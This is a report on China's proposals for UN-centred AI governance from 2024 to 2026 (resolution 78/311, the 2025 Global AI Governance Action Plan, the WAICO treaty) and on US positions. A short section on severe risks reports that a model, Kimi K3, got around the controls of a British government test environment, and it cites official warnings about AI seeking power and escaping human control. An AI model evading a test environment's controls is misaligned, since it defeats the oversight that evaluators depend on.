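# China's proposals for UN-centred AI governance and the United States' rejection, 2024–2025

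## The July 2024 General Assembly resolution on AI capacity building

Since October 2023 China has made a series of proposals for international AI governance, most of which it presents as support for the United Nations. President Xi Jinping announced the first, the Global AI Governance Initiative, at a Belt and Road forum in Beijing that month. It is a short statement of principles: all countries have an equal right to develop AI, states should not form exclusive blocs around it, and they should discuss an international AI institution within the UN framework. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries with AI. China published an action plan in July 2025, and a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai followed in July 2026. The United States backed the 2024 resolution, but in September 2025 it told the Security Council that it rejected global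 governance of AI.

Each of the 193 UN member states has one vote in the General Assembly. Its resolutions on matters like AI are recommendations and are not legally binding, whereas Security Council resolutions can be, as Axios' *Scoop* (2024) noted when the first AI resolution came up. The Assembly often adopts a text by consensus, meaning no state objects or asks for a vote. Consensus is weaker evidence of support than it sounds, because a government can dislike several paragraphs and still let a text through. Co-sponsorship is slightly stronger evidence, since a government has to put its name to the text.

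AI capacity building means helping countries, mainly developing ones, gain the skills, infrastructure, data and institutions to make, use and govern AI. In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), Secretary-General António Guterres divides what countries need into foundations (computing power, data sets, models, skills) and "enablers" such as a national AI strategy. He sorts countries into five tiers, from those with unreliable internet connections, unstable electricity and almost no expertise to those that train their own large models. In 2024, 59 per cent of member states and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

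Three other UN arrangements come up throughout this subject:

- The Global Digital Compact is the agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in September 2024. In it they called for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The Assembly set up both in August 2025, through resolution 79/325.
- The Scientific Panel (in full, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI) has 40 expert members who assess evidence. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, presented a first report in July 2026 and made no policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicize the work, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.
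- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting open to all 193 member states, with companies, academics and civil society also in the room. It met in full for the first time in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026 and has a mandate for one more session, in New York in May 2027.

### Two resolutions in one session

The United States introduced the Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024 as resolution 78/265. Axios reported that Ambassador Linda Thomas-Greenfield had worked since December to win China's support, and that American diplomats had accepted comments and changes from 120 countries. At the request of developing countries, the diplomats added language on threats to jobs, and on electricity and broadband as conditions for fair access to AI. In *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2024) singled out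 the protection of human rights as critical and named capacity building as a priority of many developing countries.

The General Assembly adopted China's resolution, 78/311, on 1 July 2024, again without a vote. *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide*, the United Nations' summary of that day's meetings, lists it alongside texts proclaiming World Fair Play Day, World Kiswahili Language Day and World Conjoined Twins Day.

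Lederer (2024), in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*, counted 123 co-sponsors for the American text, including China, and more than 140 for the Chinese one. Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) reported that China signed on to the American text at the last minute in March. Zhang (2024), in *UN adopts resolution on AI that China proposed*, an article in the state-owned China Daily, reported that the United States did the same for the Chinese text in July.

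The original sponsors looked more like two camps. The American draft had 55, including Japan, South Korea and most of Western Europe, but also Brazil, Kenya and South Africa. The Chinese draft had 28, according to the catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*. They included Cuba, Iran, Syria and Venezuela, but no Western state. Only Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were original sponsors of both. The division did not last until the day of adoption, when Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, presented the text on behalf of a group that included Brazil, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, all original sponsors of the American draft.

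Fu told reporters that the two resolutions were complementary, the American one "more general" and the Chinese one focused on capacity building. He added that China was "very appreciative of the positive role" that the United States had played. Nate Evans, spokesperson for the US mission to the UN, was also warm but claimed more of the credit for the United States, saying the next day that negotiations had produced a Chinese text that would "further the vision and approach the U.S. set out in March."

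The table compares two UN General Assembly resolutions from 2024, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* and *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*.

| | 78/265 (proposed by the US) | 78/311 (proposed by China) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Non-military AI | Non-military AI |
| Technology transfer | "On mutually agreed terms" | "On mutually agreed terms" |
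| Safeguards | 17 measures, among them risk testing before deployment, incident reporting and content labelling | A general statement that AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy |
| Human rights | Respect for human rights, plus a call to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Respect for human rights, with no call to stop using any system |
| Open source | Research into its role | Benefits and risks both noted; states to consider both as they expand its use |
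| Role of the UN | "Uniquely contributes" to global consensus on safe AI | "Central and coordinating role" in development cooperation |

### Reading the text of 78/311

The wording supports Evans to a fair degree. China's drafters copied the American definition of safe, secure and trustworthy AI almost word for word, along with its list of life-cycle stages from "pre-design" to "decommissioning". They left out a few items at the end, including "privacy preserving", and the word "privacy" does not appear in 78/311.

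Both texts leave out military AI, which made consensus much easier. A senior American official told reporters in March that the omission was "a purposeful choice", according to FedScoop's *UN passes first standalone AI resolution*. Fu said in July that military AI also mattered and that China would support a separate resolution on it.

Resolution 78/311 twice uses the phrase "on mutually agreed terms" for technology transfer, which means that the owner of a technology and the would-be recipient have to agree on a deal. The resolution therefore gives countries no claim on other people's technology. A company may refuse to license a model, and a government may refuse an export licence, without violating the resolution. The Assembly also paired its call for "equal opportunities" in AI with respect for intellectual property rights.

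Resolution 78/311, which China sponsored, refers to human rights in its operative paragraphs as well as its preamble. In paragraph 2 the Assembly encourages states to build AI into their national development plans in full respect of human rights, and in paragraph 3 it emphasizes that these rights "must be respected". This wording is less demanding than paragraph 5 of the American text, resolution 78/265, in which the Assembly asks states to give up systems that are impossible to operate in line with human rights law. A critic could test a particular surveillance system against that paragraph, but nothing in 78/311 is as specific. China had already accepted the tougher wording when it co-sponsored 78/265 in March.

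Open source is the one area where the Chinese text clearly contains more. The Assembly notes the risks and "positive benefits" of open-source software, open models and open data in spreading AI, and in paragraph 7 it encourages states to consider both when they scale up open-source AI. In *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation*, Correa (2024), who heads the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, calls the passage on open models a crucial element for those countries. That seems right about what they want, since a free model that a local university can adapt is worth more to most of them than a seminar. The resolution does not call for international agreements and common standards on AI governance, although Correa reads it that way. The closest passage is paragraph 13, on "voluntary and transparent cooperation frameworks" for capacity building.

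Almost every operative paragraph opens with "encourages" or "calls upon". No state promises money, equipment or training places. Only the Secretary-General has a definite task. In paragraph 15, the Assembly asks him for a report on the challenges that developing countries face in AI capacity building. He is to produce it "within existing resources, processes and documents", which means without a new budget.

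### How central is the UN?

Fu told reporters that China had wanted to highlight the central role the UN should play in AI governance, as "the most representative and most inclusive international forum". China has long held this position, and Fu may well have described its motive accurately, but the resolution itself is more modest.

The resolution uses the word "central" once, in paragraph 12, where the UN General Assembly supports the UN in playing "a central and coordinating role in international development cooperation". Development cooperation covers aid, training and technical help, and the UN has had a coordinating role in it for decades. The preamble describes the UN system as having "an important role" in AI capacity building. The resolution mentions governance only in the preamble, where the Assembly wants developing countries to be properly included in international "processes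 and forums" on AI governance but does not name the UN as the main forum.

A summary on the Belt and Road Portal, a Chinese government website, describes the resolution as supporting a central UN role "in international cooperation". It omits the word "development", which turns an uncontroversial sentence about aid into a much broader claim.

The American resolution comes closer to giving the UN a role in AI governance itself. In paragraph 13 of 78/265, the Assembly acknowledges that the UN system "uniquely contributes" to reaching global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The Biden administration soon sought to limit how this could be interpreted. Lynch (2024), in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, reported on a confidential paper that American diplomats gave to other governments in April 2024. They accepted the UN's unique role in achieving consensus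 but denied that this put the UN system "at the center of multilateral AI work". They also called any proposals for new panels or funds "premature". At the Global Digital Compact talks the same month, a Chinese diplomat called for the UN to be the "main channel" for AI governance.

The United States and China already disagreed about the UN's role in AI governance when the United States co-sponsored resolution 78/311 in July 2024. American diplomats could support the resolution because paragraph 12 did not address that disagreement. Under President Trump, the United States later rejected UN-centred governance far more bluntly, but it had never committed to it.

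### The business-environment clause

In paragraph 6 of the non-binding resolution, the UN General Assembly asks the international community for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" at every stage of an AI system's life.

Ten days before the vote, on 21 June 2024, the US Treasury had announced a proposed rule to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. The United States had also been limiting China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. Fu raised the investment rule at the same press conference where he thanked the Americans. Zhang quotes him on the principle of an inclusive business environment: "We don't think the actions taken by the US align with that principle." Fu urged the United States to lift the restrictions and warned that they could divide the world over AI standards and rules.

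The same adjectives had already appeared in paragraph 9 of the American resolution, in a long passage about companies, where the Assembly "recognizes the need for increased collaboration" to create such an environment. China's drafters gave the phrase its own paragraph and changed "recognizes the need" to "calls upon the international community". They also added a line to the preamble on "actions inconsistent with international law" that could hinder AI development. China often describes unilateral sanctions in such terms, so the line is probably aimed at them, though the text does not mention them.

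The clause is a non-binding recommendation to an unspecified "international community". The Assembly did not define "non-discriminatory", mention investment or export controls, or provide a way to bring a complaint. An American lawyer could also point out that the resolution covers only non-military AI, while the Treasury justified its rule on national security grounds. The Treasury issued the final rule that October.

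China gained an argument of some diplomatic value and gave up nothing for it. It can now judge American restrictions by a principle that the United States co-sponsored, in front of governments that also want access to chips and models. But a foreign AI company shut out of the Chinese market could quote paragraph 6 against China in the same way.

### What followed

On 25 September 2024, less than three months after the resolution, China and Zambia co-hosted a high-level meeting at the UN. Representatives of more than 80 countries and international organizations attended, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Foreign Minister Wang Yi used the meeting to announce the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, which the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs described as five "visions" and ten actions. It covers AI infrastructure, industrial uses, talent,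 data and safety governance. The plan is a Chinese programme, and the General Assembly never voted on it.

China proposed a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building to carry out the plan, according to a foreign ministry spokesperson's remarks carried by NetEase. At the UN, a group of friends is an informal group of member states with a shared interest. China runs this one with Zambia. Fu (2026) reported in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* that in its first two years the group held four open meetings, and three workshops in China for nearly 200 representatives of member states. Another workshop, for Africa and the Asia-Pacific, was due to be held with the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs in Zhejiang at the end of May 2026.

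That is more activity than most General Assembly resolutions lead to, but it is still small. China counts nearly 200 participants over two years, or about one official per member state. Fu gave attendance figures but didn't say what the participants' governments did differently afterwards. Training officials is also the cheapest part of capacity building, and Fu's tally doesn't include the expensive parts, computing power and electricity.

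In paragraph 15, the Assembly requested a report for its eightieth session, which ran from September 2025 to September 2026, but no separate report under that paragraph seems to have appeared. Guterres wrote his July 2025 report on financing for the previous session, in response to the Global Digital Compact. The words "existing … documents" in the request allow it to be answered within another report.

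The UN's own work on capacity building has also mostly run through the Compact. By July 2026 more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity building, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). The Secretary-General had yet to make recommendations on a Global Fund for AI. Lynch reported that the UN's advisory body on AI had proposed $10 billion to start the fund, and that the drafters of the Compact had cut this to $100 million in voluntary contributions by April 2024.

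### Why the theme wins votes

The best evidence on what governments want from the UN in this area comes from the six months of consultations before the Geneva dialogue of July 2026, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first. Most other groups put safety first.

The Scientific Panel found that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. For nearly every other government, AI is therefore a technology that others own, and each of those governments has the same single vote in the General Assembly as the United States. Many of them have little frontier AI of their own to make safe, and worry more immediately about being left without any. Company researchers and civil society groups rank these concerns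 differently, perhaps partly because they do not have to answer to voters for a lack of data centres.

The rankings date from two years after the resolution and reflect consultation submissions, not votes. But they are consistent with the sponsor lists of 2024, on which many of the same countries signed first the American text and then the Chinese one. This looks more like steady demand for help with AI than loyalty to either sponsor. A resolution on capacity building is also easy to support, because it gives poor countries a claim on the UN's attention without obliging rich ones to share their technology or money. A resolution focused on safety would eventually involve asking governments to regulate their own companies, or themselves.

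## The July 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan

On 26 July 2025, a year after the 2024 resolution, China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan (the Chinese plan) at the annual, government-sponsored World AI Conference in Shanghai. The White House had published America's AI Action Plan (the US plan) three days earlier. China probably finished most of its text before anyone in Beijing saw the US plan, although the timing made the two look like rival manifestos.

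Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking official, spoke at the opening. *Global Solidarity in the AI Era* (2025), by the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, lists his three suggestions: wider access to AI, more cooperation on innovation, and stronger joint governance. Foreign media paid more attention to his warning, reported in *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (Sobhan, 2025), that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He named no country, though China is itself one of the few leading in AI. According to the news report archived in News Sniffer's *China calls for global AI cooperation*, he listed a shortage of AI chips and restrictions on exchanges of talent among the obstacles, an apparent reference to American restrictions.

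Li called global governance "fragmented" and wanted a framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible", according to Chronicle.lu's *China's Premier Li Proposes Global AI Cooperation Organisation*. The risks he named were hallucinations (false model outputs stated as fact), deepfakes and the proliferation of AI, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025).

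### A call to "all parties"

No government signed China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). The official English text describes the plan as "put forward" and calls on "all parties to take concrete and effective actions", but it sets no budget or deadlines and provides no means of enforcement. Most of its sentences begin with "we need to", without making clear who "we" are. The Chinese original mostly has no grammatical subject, which is normal in official Chinese but also leaves unclear who is supposed to act.

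Chinese state media gave the text somewhat more standing than the foreign ministry, which used the word "published". China Daily reported that the conference "adopted" it. In *A new paradigm*, an opinion piece in the same newspaper, Liu (2025) described it as "jointly initiated by China and global partners", though the text names no partners.

The plan has a UN document number. In *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General*, Fu (2025) asked the Secretary-General to circulate it to the General Assembly as further follow-up to the Global Digital Compact. Member states routinely circulate papers this way, and the Assembly does not vote on them. The plan therefore has less formal backing than the 2024 resolution.

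### The 13 points

- Points 1 to 4, 6 and 9 are about building and using AI. The drafters want more clean power, networks and data centres, a "unified computing power standard system", and AI in factories, hospitals, farms and smart cities. They want to explore a global platform for sharing data, and they want public services to adopt AI early. Point 4 includes help for the Global South (a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania) in "truly accessing and utilizing AI".
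- Point 5 is about open source: cross-border developer communities, shared technical documentation, and the "open flow of non-sensitive technology resources". The drafters did not define "non-sensitive", so each government can decide for itself what to hold back.
- Point 7 proposes joint "energy and water efficiency standards" for AI, low-power chips and efficient algorithms. The White House promised that same week to "reject radical climate dogma" in building data centres.
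- Point 8 is about technical standards. It names the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which is a UN agency, and two bodies outside the UN, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).
- Point 10 covers safety: risk assessment, testing, "categorized and tiered management approaches", information sharing and emergency response.
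- Point 11 is about the UN.
- Point 12 is about AI capacity building. The drafters "encourage leading countries in AI" to build infrastructure with developing countries, set up joint laboratories, run training and create data sets. They also suggest platforms on which countries would recognize each other's safety assessments.
- Point 13 encourages companies, think tanks and international forums to exchange experience.

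In *中国发布人工智能全球治理行动计划,传递出哪些信号?*, Tsinghua University professor Liang Zheng told Chen and Zhang (2025) that the plan is based first on development, then on open cooperation, and then on effective governance. The order and number of the plan's points support this reading.

The Chinese and English versions differ in places. The Chinese text, published in Huanqiu's *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (2025), says AI "can also be" (也可以是) an international public good, while the English text says it already is one. Li said that AI "should become" one, according to CGTN (2025). His wording is the most sensible of the three, since most advanced AI is a commercial product. In point 8, the Chinese version refers to "relying on" (依托) the ITU, ISO and IEC to speed up standards, while the English version only supports their "role". The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so a "safety governance framework" in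 the English text could be about accidents, hackers or state security, and the Chinese term does not specify which.

### The UN's share of the work

Point 11 contains the strongest language on the UN. The English version reads as a list of three separate tasks: to "take the U.N. as the main channel", to help developing countries bridge the digital divide, and to promote a "multilateral global digital governance system". In the Chinese version, the only task is to build that governance system, with the UN as the main channel and closing the divide as the goal. This makes the Chinese version the clearer claim for UN-centred governance. It goes well beyond the 2024 resolution, in which the Assembly gave the UN a central role only in development cooperation.

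The same sentence limits the system, which is to respect national sovereignty and "developmental differences". "Multilateral" means that governments run it. A state that disliked a rule could cite sovereignty or developmental differences as a reason not to adopt it. China, like every other state, would keep full control over AI at home.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan also backed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly set up a month later. It called for both to start work early and to "facilitate meaningful discussions on global AI governance". This support for the UN process came at a useful time, although neither body can test models or make rules.

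The Action Plan leaves most of the practical work to bodies outside the UN. It divides standards work between the ITU, a UN agency, and ISO and the IEC, with a large role for industry. It assigns infrastructure, laboratories, training and the mutual recognition of safety assessments to "leading countries in AI", which in practice means China, the United States and a handful of others. Open-source projects depend on developers and companies. Point 10, on safety, does not mention the UN. The plan puts the UN at the centre of discussion and of the effort to close the digital divide, but gives it little to do in areas that would require inspecting or restraining AI developers.

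The plan also does not mention WAICO, the new intergovernmental body that Li proposed on the same day. Someone who read only the plan would conclude that China wanted to work through existing institutions. The omission may be because the conference published the plan, whereas the Chinese government proposed WAICO. It also spared the drafters from explaining how a new organization would fit with a UN "main channel".

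### Compared with the US plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), by contrast, lists recommended actions for federal agencies and names a lead agency for most of them. The plan is not a law, but the agencies answer to the president who endorsed it.

| | Chinese plan | US plan |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | AI "for good and in service of humanity", with an emphasis on development | Winning a "race to achieve global dominance" |
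| International bodies | UN as main channel; ITU, ISO and IEC for standards | Cooperation among "like-minded nations"; American advocacy inside existing bodies |
| Open models | Cross-border communities and shared resources | Leading open models "founded on American values"; release is up to the developer |
| Safety testing | A shared system for testing and evaluating risk, with no agency named | Federal tests of frontier models for cyber and weapons risks, with developers' cooperation |

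The two governments are closest on open models, which both want to spread. Neither proposes restricting the release of dangerous ones. The White House says it wants open models to spread because they could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value". China has the same interest, because its companies make many of the leading open models, but the Global AI Governance Action Plan mentions only lower barriers and wider access.

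The two plans also agree more on safety research than their tone suggests. The White House concedes that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and proposes a research programme on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. China also calls for more investment in interpretability, in Point 10 of its plan. Both plans provide for sharing information on threats and responding to incidents. The American plan is more specific. It directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to check whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. But its arrangements for sharing information are mainly domestic, while China wants an international framework.

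China and the United States disagree deeply about international bodies, though the US plan does not recommend leaving any of them. The administration wants to use its position inside them to promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence, including China's. For export controls, it prefers agreements among smaller groups of states to "sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies".

The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* criticizes the US plan for treating partners largely as potential customers or as obstacles. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that China's plan avoids naming the United States or any other country. A developing country would probably find the Chinese text more pleasant to read. But this comparison slightly favours China, because the US plan is a work programme for a government and the Chinese plan is a diplomatic appeal. A domestic Chinese industrial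 strategy would be a fairer match for the US plan.

### What point 10 would require

To carry out point 10, governments would first need a common scale of danger, because tiered management means stricter rules for more dangerous systems. They would then need tests to place each model on that scale, and some reason to trust tests done in other countries. To share information about threats, they would need a channel, an agreed format and a reporting deadline. They would also have to make AI services traceable to a provider, which is hard to combine with point 5 because anyone can modify an open model and pass it on.

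That would be a serious safety regime, but little of it exists. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, that countries still had no basis for recognizing each other's audit standards or risk tiers. The essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, also describes several incidents in 2026 in which a single flaw in a widely used open model harmed companies in dozens of countries, and incompatible disclosure rules delayed the response.

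Point 10 also sets no threshold at which a developer must stop, and it does not mention military AI, biological weapons or the loss of human control over AI. Chinese officials had already considered the last of these risks. A safety framework released under China's cyberspace regulator in September 2024 raised the possibility that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) recounts. The drafters of the 2025 plan may have thought that mentioning loss of control would put off governments whose main concern was getting access to AI.

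Zeng Yi, a Chinese AI safety researcher, has argued for two ideas that are not in the plan and go considerably further than it does. In an interview with People's Daily (2026), the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, Zeng praised China's earlier governance initiative but argued that the world needs an efficient international institution with the power to get things done. Zeng added that it would be better to slow down slightly than to rush and put humanity in danger.

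### Severe risks since 2025

Chinese officials have since become more explicit about the risk of losing control of AI. In September 2025 the cyberspace regulator's expanded framework described a sudden "leap" in AI's intelligence, after which AI might seek power. The framework also added preventing loss of control as a principle. In May 2026 regulators issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. According to The Straits Times, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference that AI should "always remain under human control".

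The guidelines matter most here because they place demands on companies. China allows developers to commission outside safety assessments but has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, which the American developer Anthropic has advocated. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, showed the need for testing in August 2026, when it got around the controls of a British government test environment.

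Qing Yuan's essay of November 2026 goes furthest, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter version published eleven days later, repeats the warning. According to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, calls it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's view rather than a change of policy, and notes that the essay doesn't call for a slowdown.

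The caution seems justified because the remedies are much milder than the diagnosis. Qing Yuan wants firm safety red lines and AI under human control, but rejects any single regulatory template. Because broad agreement is out of reach for now, the essay recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. Those projects might build some trust, but they would do little about a model that had escaped its developers.

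Four days after the essay appeared, President Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short record of their meeting adds little detail.

### The July 2026 cooperation plan

China's main follow-up to the 13 points has been on development. On 17 July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, and other departments issued a plan for international cooperation on AI. It covers eight areas, including data, computing power, open source, applications and talent, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). It also includes more support for AI capacity building in developing countries. Unlike the 2025 plan, it comes from named government departments, so other countries know whom to ask about progress. With the plan, the commission published ten case studies of Chinese projects abroad.

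Case studies a government picks itself are weak evidence of results. A July 2026 report from Fudan University in Shanghai offers a better test. It says cooperation should leave countries with their own computing infrastructure, skilled people, models in local languages and tools for safety evaluation, and should not stop at buying equipment, connecting to platforms or short training courses. The workshops China has held for UN member states since 2024 are short training courses of this kind.

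## The World AI Cooperation Organization, from proposal to treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, in the speech in which he warned that AI could become an "exclusive game". The Chinese government was considering Shanghai for the headquarters. It presented WAICO as a supplement to the UN, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025* (2025).

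President Xi took the proposal to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes this as the first time China's top leader had formally raised it at a multilateral summit. Xi wanted countries to cooperate on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. The United States skipped the leaders' part of the summit, as Tanner and colleagues note.

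Within a year, representatives of 29 states signed the treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before the annual World AI Conference opened. No country had formally announced beforehand that it would join, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), summarizing a Reuters report. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

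Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more signatories: Dominica on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July. By 9 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun put the number of founding members at 38, the business news outlet Yicai reported. It is unclear which state was the 38th.

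### Is the agreement in force?

A state that signs a treaty usually also has to ratify or accept it before it is bound, so most of the 38 "founding members" are not yet legally members. The agreement enters into force after three ratifications (Magliveras, 2026).

The standing committee of China's legislature approved ratification of the WAICO agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), making China the first member to ratify. Russia was second. Its government published a decree accepting the agreement on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. It is unclear whether a third state had followed by early December, so WAICO may not yet exist in law.

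WAICO does not seem to be operating. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, noted in August 2026 that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. In November Guo was still talking about preparations. China may well have officials working on the launch, but there is no sign of a named head, a permanent staff or a budget. The Council, which has to set members' contributions, cannot meet until the agreement is in force.

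Three ratifications is a very low threshold for a world organization. It lets China open WAICO quickly, but Magliveras points out that a council of three would defeat the purpose of setting up an international organization.

### How WAICO would work

According to Magliveras, the agreement gives WAICO four aims: AI that puts people first and is available to all, an open and non-discriminatory environment for developing it, more equal access to it between countries, and joint work on its risks. WAICO would deal only with civilian AI, the same limit that made the two UN resolutions of 2024 easier to pass.

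WAICO's functions are to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, cooperate on AI capacity building, support open-source development and work with other international organizations. It is also to "align and coordinate" members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and to promote global AI governance and "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework".

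The organization has two organs, a Council of all members that makes the decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council elects a chairperson at its annual plenary session, taking fair geographical distribution into account. The agreement gives no details of the chairperson's powers, which the Council will presumably have to settle in its rules of procedure.

The Council tries for consensus first. If that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, provided at least two-thirds of all members attend. If all 38 signatories ratified, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes could pass a decision. With only three members, two would have to attend, and both would have to agree unless one abstained. Magliveras thinks one vote would be enough, but one is less than two-thirds of two. Magliveras mentions no veto or weighted voting, so on paper China could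 lose a vote.

Members pay annual contributions, which the Council sets on a scale based on each country's contribution class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The Council may also consider how developed a country is. The agreement leaves the amounts to be decided later. WAICO can also earn money from its projects and accept contributions from other governments, companies and individuals.

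Allowing corporate contributions means that a Chinese AI company could help pay for an organization that coordinates AI standards. The Council must approve these contributions, and they must not distort WAICO's purposes. But the governments on the Council may also be hoping for cheap access to that company's products.

Any state may apply to join, and the agreement lists no criteria, but existing members decide on applications through the Council. According to SESEC, the Council can also admit non-member states and intergovernmental organizations as observers. Neither SESEC nor Magliveras mentions seats for companies, academics or civil society, all of whom attended the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's written notice and pay what it owes.

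### Could it make binding rules?

Magliveras thinks WAICO could produce hard law on AI, in the form of binding principles and guidelines, without needing a new treaty. The functions he lists only weakly support this view. Members are to align, coordinate, build consensus and share best practices, but none of the functions is to inspect an AI developer, approve a model or penalize a government.

The Chinese government has also promised prospective members that WAICO will ask little of them. A Xinhua report of 19 July 2026 described the organization as a platform for exchange and cooperation, and said that joining would not bring "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development or affect its dealings with third parties. That wording still allows for necessary constraints, but China is unlikely to start by imposing binding rules on members it recruited on this basis.

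Technical standards are a likelier source of influence. The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), an intergovernmental body of mostly post-Soviet states, puts harmonizing standards first among WAICO's functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). If ministries in three dozen countries buy AI systems built to a common specification, suppliers will follow it even if no treaty requires it. Chinese companies would gain most if the specification resembled their own products. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards.

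### Who has joined

The table shows the 37 signatories that SESEC listed in August 2026. SESEC counts Russia under Asia.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa (north to south) | Algeria, Senegal, Ethiopia, Cameroon, Kenya, Congo (Brazzaville), Zambia, Mozambique, Lesotho, South Africa | Sudan, Togo, Tanzania |
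| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

No G7 country or European Union member is on the list. Magliveras expects the EU to stay away because it already has a binding AI law. India's absence counts against the idea, which he also mentions, that WAICO is an offshoot of the BRICS group of large emerging economies. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates helped China present its 2024 resolution but had not signed the treaty by August. Thailand, whose prime minister spoke at the opening of the Shanghai conference, is not on the list either.

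The members include opponents of the United States, such as Cuba, Iran, Russia and Venezuela, as well as countries that have worked with it on AI and technology. Brazil, Kenya and South Africa were original sponsors of the American AI resolution in March 2024. Kazakhstan, another member, also belongs to Pax Silica, the US-led group on technology supply chains.

Ten of WAICO's 29 original signatories were African states, as were 13 of the 37 in August. Speakers at a discussion that Tanner and colleagues held in July 2026 for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said that WAICO had few African participants, which doesn't match these figures. However, most African states, including Nigeria and Egypt, had not signed.

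The China Centre for International Science and Technology Exchange, a Chinese body, estimates that the 37 cover nearly half of the world's land and people. On standard population figures, their share of people is closer to two-fifths, and China alone makes up more than 40 per cent of that. Land and population also have little to do with AI. On the Scientific Panel's figures for AI supercomputers, WAICO's members other than China hold about a tenth of the computing power together with Europe, Japan, India, the Gulf states and everyone else.

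WAICO thus has one major supplier of AI and 37 countries that are mostly customers. SESEC also notes that most members have limited technical capabilities, and asks how WAICO will balance capacity building with setting standards. Equal votes would not remove the imbalance, because a government that depends on China for models, training and data centres will hesitate to vote against Beijing.

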